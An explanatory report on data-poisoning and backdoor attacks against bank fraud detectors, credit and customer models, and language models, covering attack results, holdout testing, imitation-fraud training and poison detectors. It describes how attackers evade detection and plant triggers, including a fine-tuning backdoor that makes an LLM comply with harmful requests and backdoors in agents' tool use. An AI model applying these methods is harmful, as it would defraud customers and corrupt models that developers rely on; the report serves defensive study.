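In the 2021–22 master's thesis *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Ventura tested eight detectors using data from the same periods. Six were of the same types as in the paper by Paladini and colleagues, and the other two, LightGBM and CatBoost, also use boosted decision trees. Trained on unpoisoned data, the detectors performed well. The best, an active-learning system, missed 12 of 2,323 frauds and raised about 3,500 false alarms on 377,000 legitimate transfers.

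Ventura's attacker could control more features of each transfer, and its oracle combined several models. The bank detected between 0% and 50% of the attacks when the attacker knew the features and the schedule, compared with more than 58% in Monti's earlier thesis, on which both projects built. The attacker did even better when it knew nothing about the detector. Ventura attributes this to the oracle's weekly retraining, which sped up the attack. Raising the number of transfers was harder and less cautious than raising the amounts, and it worked less well.

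The sums were also much larger. With full knowledge and transfers to Italian accounts, even the cautious version of the attack stole between €975,000 and more than €2.5 million from 15 customers over up to eight weeks. The upper figure is about €167,000 per customer, although these customers' average transfer was less than €1,800. Transfers to foreign accounts, which look more suspicious, brought in between €70,000 and €175,000.

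Few customers would lose €167,000 without noticing. Paladini and colleagues assume that the bank protects a victim only when its detector flags a transfer, because bank staff normally review only flagged payments. That assumption is reasonable for staff reviews, but it ignores reports from customers. Even their smaller black-box theft, against the support vector machine, averaged nearly €12,000 per victim. Once one of those victims called, the bank would stop the theft from that account and correct the label on every stolen payment.

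### Slow poisoning and late labels

A patient attacker might try to stay below the level that customers notice, much as the attacker in the network-monitor experiment added a little more junk traffic each week. Zeng and colleagues list manipulating incremental retraining as one way to poison credit and fraud models, and they count manipulation that persists across updates among the field's open problems. They also warn that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks rather than under real operating conditions.

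Late complaints limit how far slow poisoning can go. Suppose a bank retrains every two weeks, the attacker gets 20 stolen payments accepted in each period, and every customer complains after six weeks:

| Weeks since the attack began | Stolen payments labelled legitimate | Stolen payments labelled fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | 0 |
| 12 | 60 | 60 |
| 18 | 60 | 120 |

The number of wrong labels stops growing after six weeks, while the bank keeps collecting correctly labelled examples of the same fraud. From the twelfth week on, the evidence against the attacker is at least as strong as the evidence in its favour. To keep going, the attacker would have to change its methods faster than customers complain, or steal sums so small that many customers never report them.

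A simulation that leaves out complaints misses this reversal and can't show what a given rise in error would mean for a real bank. A model's error may climb steeply over ten or fifteen rounds of retraining on artificial data, but only if nobody corrects the labels between rounds.

Some banks' training methods may help the attacker in the early weeks. Paladini and colleagues gave recent transfers more weight to keep up with changing habits, counting one from two months earlier about 72% as much as a new one. The newest payments also have the least reliable labels. A bank can reduce this risk by keeping payments labelled legitimate out of training until most complaints have come in, while using confirmed frauds immediately. It must then correct for the surplus of frauds in its recent data, and it will be slower to recognise new but harmless habits.

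In the simulations, the cautious strategy also stole less than the fastest one in all 12 comparisons in which the attacker relied on a surrogate (six detectors at two levels of knowledge). Against the support vector machine in the black-box setting, it stole €187,034, compared with €349,876 for the fastest strategy, and the bank detected fraud against a larger share of the cautious strategy's victims. Two months may be too short for slow poisoning to show its advantages, but a longer attack would also give customers more time to complain.

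Changes in genuine behaviour could hide a slow attack. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) distinguishes isolated false records from false records that together form a pattern. Isolated records don't trigger false alarms about changed behaviour, but they can make it harder for a model to adjust to a real change. An invented pattern can escape outlier detection and do much more damage, but the attacker needs to know a lot about the real data to construct one. Malware on 30 devices would reveal those customers' habits, but not how the habits of the bank's other 58,000 customers were changing.

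### Training on imitation frauds

Paladini and colleagues tried to counter the attack by removing outliers with two kinds of anomaly detection. They found no consistent benefit, because the attacker had designed the transfers to look normal for each victim. They argue that TRIM, which keeps the records that fit a model best, wouldn't suit this problem either, since these frauds aren't outliers and harm only a few customers.

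They proposed training the detector on imitation frauds before an attacker sends real ones. The bank takes random genuine transfers and keeps the amount and time, which an attacker can choose to match the customer's habits. It replaces the details that would usually give a thief away, such as the recipient's account and the internet connection. The bank then runs these imitations through its detector, labels those that get through as fraud, and retrains. These are the average reductions in the amount stolen:

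| Detector | Attacker with the surrogate, black-box | Attacker with an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 99% | 76% |
| Random forest | 93% | 70% |
| Support vector machine | 91% | 73% |
| Logistic regression | 75% | 56% |
| Neural network | 57% | 35% |
| Active learning | 6% | 24% |

Most of the benefit came from catching the attacker's first transfer. Once a payment got through, the defended detectors were less effective against the larger payments that followed. Active learning gained little, and in one black-box setting the defence increased the amount stolen by 31.89%. The paper's introduction mistakenly gives this figure as the smallest decrease.

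The defence also raised the number of false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. A bank that wrongly flagged 500 transfers a day would wrongly flag about 570 to 910 with the defence in place. When a customer buys a new phone and pays a new landlord, the activity looks a lot like an imitation fraud.

Paladini and colleagues designed both the attack and the defence, and both assume that the thief logs in from a device other than the customer's. Some malware redirects payments that customers make from their own devices. Those transfers come over the customer's usual connection, so the defence might be less effective against them. The defence also requires a training set that was clean before the attack, which the researchers had because experts had inspected the bank's transfers by hand.

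### Testing a new model before release

A bank can test each retrained model on a holdout set before putting it into use. Suppose the set contains 400 frauds and the model catches 88% of them. The standard error of that recall is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{400}} \approx 0.016$$

or about 1.6 percentage points. A fall to 83% would be about three standard errors, too large to dismiss as chance. The fall to 47% that Kure and colleagues reported for insurance fraud would be about 25. If the holdout set is clean, a bank would see damage on that scale before the model handled a single payment.

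Narrow damage is easier to miss. If the attacker's kind of fraud accounts for 8 of the 400 frauds and the new model misses all of them, recall falls by at most two points. The bank could still find the problem by looking at the frauds the old model caught and the new one missed, but not if the holdout set contains no examples of that kind. Backdoors are hard to test for because the trigger won't be in the holdout set either.

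A bank can also miss damage that builds up slowly. If each release loses one point of recall, none looks much worse than the one before it, but after five releases the loss equals the fall from 88% to 83%. The bank should therefore compare each new model with both its predecessor and a model from several months earlier.

These checks depend on labels that the attacker hasn't influenced. If the bank takes its holdout set from the same stream of payments as its training set, both will contain undiscovered frauds. Suppose the holdout set has 400 known frauds and another 100 that the bank has labelled legitimate. If a poisoned model catches 352 of the known frauds and none of the others, its measured recall is 88%, but its true recall is 352 out of 500, or 70%.

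The bank may even choose the poisoned model over a clean one. If the clean model catches the same 352 known frauds and 75 of the undiscovered ones, the test counts those 75 as false alarms. The poisoned model then appears to have the same recall and fewer false alarms, so the bank releases it. A larger holdout set from the same source would only increase the bank's confidence in the wrong model.

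The simplest remedy is to test the detector only on payments old enough that customers have had time to complain. This test set is out of date by the length of the wait, so the bank learns little from it about the latest frauds. The bank can supplement it by asking a random sample of customers whether they made a recent payment that the detector accepted.

Random checks need a large sample because successful frauds are rare. In the black-box simulation with the most injections, about 113 stolen payments got through among roughly 170,000 transfers over two months. The bank would have to check about 4,500 transfers at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one stolen payment. It could check fewer by concentrating on payments to new recipients. If those were a tenth of all transfers and included every stolen one, 450 checks would be enough.

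The European Union's AI Act covers the origin of training data and poisoning, but its strictest rules don't apply to bank fraud detectors. Under its requirements for high-risk systems, which aren't in force yet, developers must keep track of where their data came from and make their training and test data as free of errors as possible. They must also take appropriate measures against attempts to manipulate the training data, and prevent biased outputs from becoming inputs to systems that keep learning. Models that judge whether a person is creditworthy count as high-risk, so a lender's default model would have to meet these requirements. The Act excludes systems that detect financial fraud from the high-risk category, so each bank will have to decide for itself whether to keep an independently checked holdout set for its fraud detector.

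## Planting a hidden trigger without seeing the model

A bank can use an independently checked holdout set to detect a retrained model that performs worse than before. The set offers little protection against a backdoored model, which performs normally until an input contains the attacker's trigger. Backdoors also suit an attacker who gets no feedback, because planting one requires neither the victim model's gradients nor a list of its most influential training records.

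### An association that clean data don't contradict

Suppose an attacker adds 101 emails that contain an invented word and are labeled "ham" to the training data of SpamBayes, the spam filter that Nelson and colleagues attacked. No other email contains the word, so its score falls from a neutral 0.5 to 0.005, and the filter treats it as strong evidence that a message is legitimate. The score is the same whether the filter trains on 10,000 clean emails or 10 million, because emails without the word don't affect it.

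Poison that distorts an ordinary word's score has less effect when more clean data contains that word. The 101 dictionary emails in the earlier example raised a rare word's score from 0.13 to 0.97, but only because three of the 10,000 clean emails contained it. With 10 million clean emails in the same proportions, 3,000 would contain the word, and the same attack would leave its score at 0.03.

Logistic regression works similarly. Each record changes a weight in proportion to the record's value for the corresponding feature, so a loan without the trigger doesn't change the trigger's weight. Only the poisoned loans do, and they all move it in the same direction. The attacker doesn't need to know the other weights, but does need to know that the trigger is rare in genuine data.

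A neural network has no separate weight for each possible trigger, so clean records could interfere with the association. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a single neuron that can learn a feature of its own. They asked how strong a trigger must be, meaning how far it moves a record from where it would otherwise lie, when the attacker poisons a share $\pi$ of one class. For a given success rate, the required strength $\alpha$ is

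$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \;\text{ for a linear model}, \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \;\text{ for a model that learns the feature}$$

If the poisoned share falls a hundredfold, a linear model needs a trigger ten times as strong, but the neuron needs one only about three times as strong. This scaling still doesn't predict that a constant number of poisoned records is enough, because the neuron needs a trigger about twice as strong if the clean data grow twentyfold and the number of poisoned records stays the same.

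*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) finds that in some simple models the trigger's influence peaks at a certain strength and then declines, so an attacker can make a trigger too strong. It also finds that the trigger's success and the model's accuracy on clean data depend on separate quantities.

General damage depends much more on the share of poisoned data. Training on clean data ends at the bottom of the loss curve, where the slope is zero. So if a contamination rate $\varepsilon$ shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, the loss on clean data rises only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves this for smooth losses, but in the paper's experiments on language models the exponent wasn't a whole number. The paper's explanation involves data in which rare, extreme examples carry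 much of the signal.

Adding clean data reduces the damage under either law. If the clean data grow twentyfold while the amount of poison stays the same, the damage falls 400-fold under the square law and about sevenfold with an exponent of 2/3, one of the values the theory allows.

### A few hundred documents among billions of words

Developers train larger language models on more text, so if an attacker had to poison a fixed share of that text, larger models would be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether attackers need a fixed share. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training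 text.

The attack was designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a harmless behaviour chosen for testing. Its effect was measured by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 made the text noticeably worse. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, so their share of the training data fell in inverse proportion to its size. The last column below shows how many documents of the same length would make up 0.1% of the data, the share that Zhang and colleagues had used in an earlier experiment:

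| Model parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | About 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same training step made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to be updated on poisoned text a certain number of separate times to learn the backdoor.

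The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model using a smaller dataset. In this test the trigger made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. With $n$ training examples, of which $k$ were poisoned, the results fitted the formula

$$\text{success rate} = 0.86\; n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

According to this formula, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples to reach a given success rate when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the results about as well.

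### How far the result extends

A later test supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but the attack needed more of them. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using a backdoor that affected how the model used software tools. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Backdoors often succeeded from about 1,000 examples.

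The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on how the victim trains. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90 as they reduced the training step size. An attacker who gets no feedback doesn't know the step size and can't check whether the backdoor works, so they have to guess how many poisoned examples to supply.

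Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviour may require more data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly objects that producing gibberish is far simpler than stealing data and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading ones. In its summary of the study, Anthropic adds that attackers were already limited more by the difficulty of getting any documents into the training data than by the number they could write.

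It is also unclear whether such a backdoor would survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. In small tests, Souly and colleagues trained the German-switching models to answer in English, which reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero in one model and to below 30% in another. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that backdoors planted in the initial training survived three stages of clean training in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. One of the two attack designs was much weaker than the other. The attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, about 600 times the share in the 13-billion-parameter experiment, so the result doesn't show that a backdoor planted with 250 documents would last.

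### Backdoors in models of bank customers

Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2023), in *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, tested backdoors in models that read a bank customer's payments in order. Each payment appears as a merchant category code, which indicates the type of business. The trigger consisted of one or more codes added to a customer's history, and the attacker poisoned 10% of the training sequences. The models predicted one of two outcomes, which were about equally common in each dataset:

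| Prediction | Customer histories | Accuracy of clean models | Same prediction from clean and poisoned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the customer will leave | 3,890 | 55–64% | 62% |
| Which of two age groups the customer is in | 29,862 | 58–64% | 75% |
| Whether the customer is married | 721,580 | 62–63% | 87% |

The last column covers a model poisoned only through its training data, with a two-code trigger. On the smallest dataset, its predictions differed from a clean model's for 38% of customers, so a bank that compared the two would notice a difference. But Ermilova and colleagues don't report how often two separately trained clean models disagree. They could also disagree often, given the low accuracy and small number of histories.

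The success rates for this attack appear in plots, not in a table. As the share of poisoned histories rose, success approached 100% and accuracy on clean histories didn't fall substantially. The attack failed in some runs, especially against a transformer on the smallest dataset and a convolutional network on the two smaller ones. Common merchant codes also worked as triggers, but the attacker needed more of them than of rare codes, as we would expect if clean data contradicted the link between trigger and label. The steady accuracy is weak evidence of stealth, because these models were only slightly more accurate than guessing, which would get half the answers right.

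The attacker in this version doesn't need access to the model but must choose the labels of a tenth of the histories, which is about 72,000 customers in the largest dataset.

Ermilova and colleagues got their best concealment from two other attacks that both require access to the model. One starts from a clean model's weights and changes only how the model represents the trigger codes. It succeeded 82–86% of the time on the marital status dataset and 41–76% on the others, with no loss of clean accuracy. The other adds a component that detects the trigger and sends marked histories to a separate classifier, so the attacker must control the model's design. The separate classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer in 95–99.9% of cases. An employee or contractor who trains the bank's models could use either attack, but an outside data supplier couldn't.

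Backdoors have also worked on tables of customer records. *CatBack* (2025) reports success rates above 80% in most tests on one dataset and broadly similar results on others, including one of credit card records. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) considers an attacker who knows neither the model's parameters nor its design but can read the training data, which the broker cannot.

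In their survey of financial AI, Zeng and colleagues classify backdoors under federated learning, in which several institutions train a shared model by exchanging updates instead of data. A participant normally receives the shared model during training, so it gets the feedback that the broker lacks.

### Why accuracy on clean data stays high

A backdoor that affects only records with the trigger can lower measured accuracy by at most those records' share of the holdout set, as with errors in a rare class. Suppose the trigger appears by chance in one genuine loan application in a million. A holdout set of 10,000 applications then has about a 1% chance of containing an example, and a single example would change accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

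Poisoning could also cause errors on records without the trigger, but Seddik and Seddik show that, in their model, this effect is proportional to the square of the poisoned share. Khan and Abusaqer compared backdoors with random label flips in image classifiers and found that the backdoors worked on 97–100% of inputs containing the trigger. At a contamination rate of 5%, the backdoor did not reduce the accuracy of logistic regression on handwritten digits, whereas random label flips reduced it by 2.4 percentage points.

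Souly and colleagues tested a model with the German-switching backdoor on eight standard language-model benchmarks, and no score differed from the clean model's by more than one percentage point.

### Finding the poisoned records

A model usually learns a consistent trigger more easily than it learns the real task, so poisoned records tend to have low loss after training. Many detectors rely on this weakness of backdoors to find poisoned records.

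This makes TRIM a poor defence here, since it keeps the records that a model fits best. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes the opposite approach. The defender selects the records with the lowest loss, trains on them, and narrows the selection until it is mostly poison. A model trained on this selection learns the backdoor well and can help identify the remaining poisoned records. The defender then removes the records identified as poisoned and trains a new model on the rest. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) calls this family of defences "dataset splitting" and notes that the records selected as clean should contain almost no poison.

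Detectors can work well against one backdoor and fail against another. *RPP* (2026) compares many of them on ten attacks against image classifiers. These are the results for five detectors on BadNets, a simple early attack, and on Narcissus, which leaves the labels correct:

| Detector | BadNets: poison caught | BadNets: clean images flagged | Narcissus: poison caught | Narcissus: clean images flagged |
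|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 97.8% | 2.8% | 9.3% | 26.7% |
| Confusion training | 93.9% | 8.7% | 22.1% | 17.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 93.1% | 5.6% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| ASSET | 89.9% | 17.8% | 92.1% | 4.3% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 86.4% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 2.8% |

If activation clustering had the same error rates on the lender's records, it would catch 293 of the broker's 300 forgeries in the easier case and discard about 270 genuine loans. In the harder case, it would catch 28 and discard about 2,600. ASSET did well on both of these attacks but caught only 53% of the poison in a third, Sleeper Agent, so a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't just pick the detector with the best score.

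An imperfect filter can still help if the attack requires a minimum number of poisoned records. In the gibberish experiment, removing 150 of the 250 documents would have left 100, which was too few to work. An attacker who expected a filter to catch 95% of the poisoned documents would have to send 5,000 to get 250 through. Language-model developers can also tolerate false alarms better than a lender can, because they have far more data to spare.

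Defenses that limit each record's influence, such as differential privacy, are less useful against hundreds of poisoned records. If one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1.1, the limit for 250 records is $1.1^{250}$, or about 20 billion, which is too high to rule out any outcome in practice.

### Finding or disabling the trigger

A defender can also search for the trigger in the finished model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) compares how many examples an attacker needs to plant a trigger with how many a defender needs to find it. Each trigger in the experiment was one to ten pieces of text that all had to be present. The defender usually needed about as many examples as the attacker, and at most roughly three times as many. However, the defender had correct labels showing which inputs should set off the backdoor. A lender would start to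 get similar information only after it had approved marked applications and the borrowers had stopped paying.

A defender can check the model's actions as it works without finding the trigger. *SilentCall* also describes a detector that examines each call the model makes to a software tool. In a test on 10,007 tool calls, it caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones, with an average delay of about half a second. An agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day would set off about 17 false alarms a day.

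A lender could similarly check whether replacing each field of an application in turn with a typical value changes the decision. With 30 fields, this takes 30 extra predictions per applicant. A trigger that needs several fields at once is no harder to disable, since changing any one of them breaks it. The decision would change for many honest applications too, because a high income or a clean repayment record can properly decide a loan. The lender could therefore limit manual reviews to approvals that depend on a field with no obvious bearing on repayment. That would miss a trigger hidden in an unusual but plausible income. The check could also fail if an application contained several marks and the attacker had trained the model to respond to any one of them.
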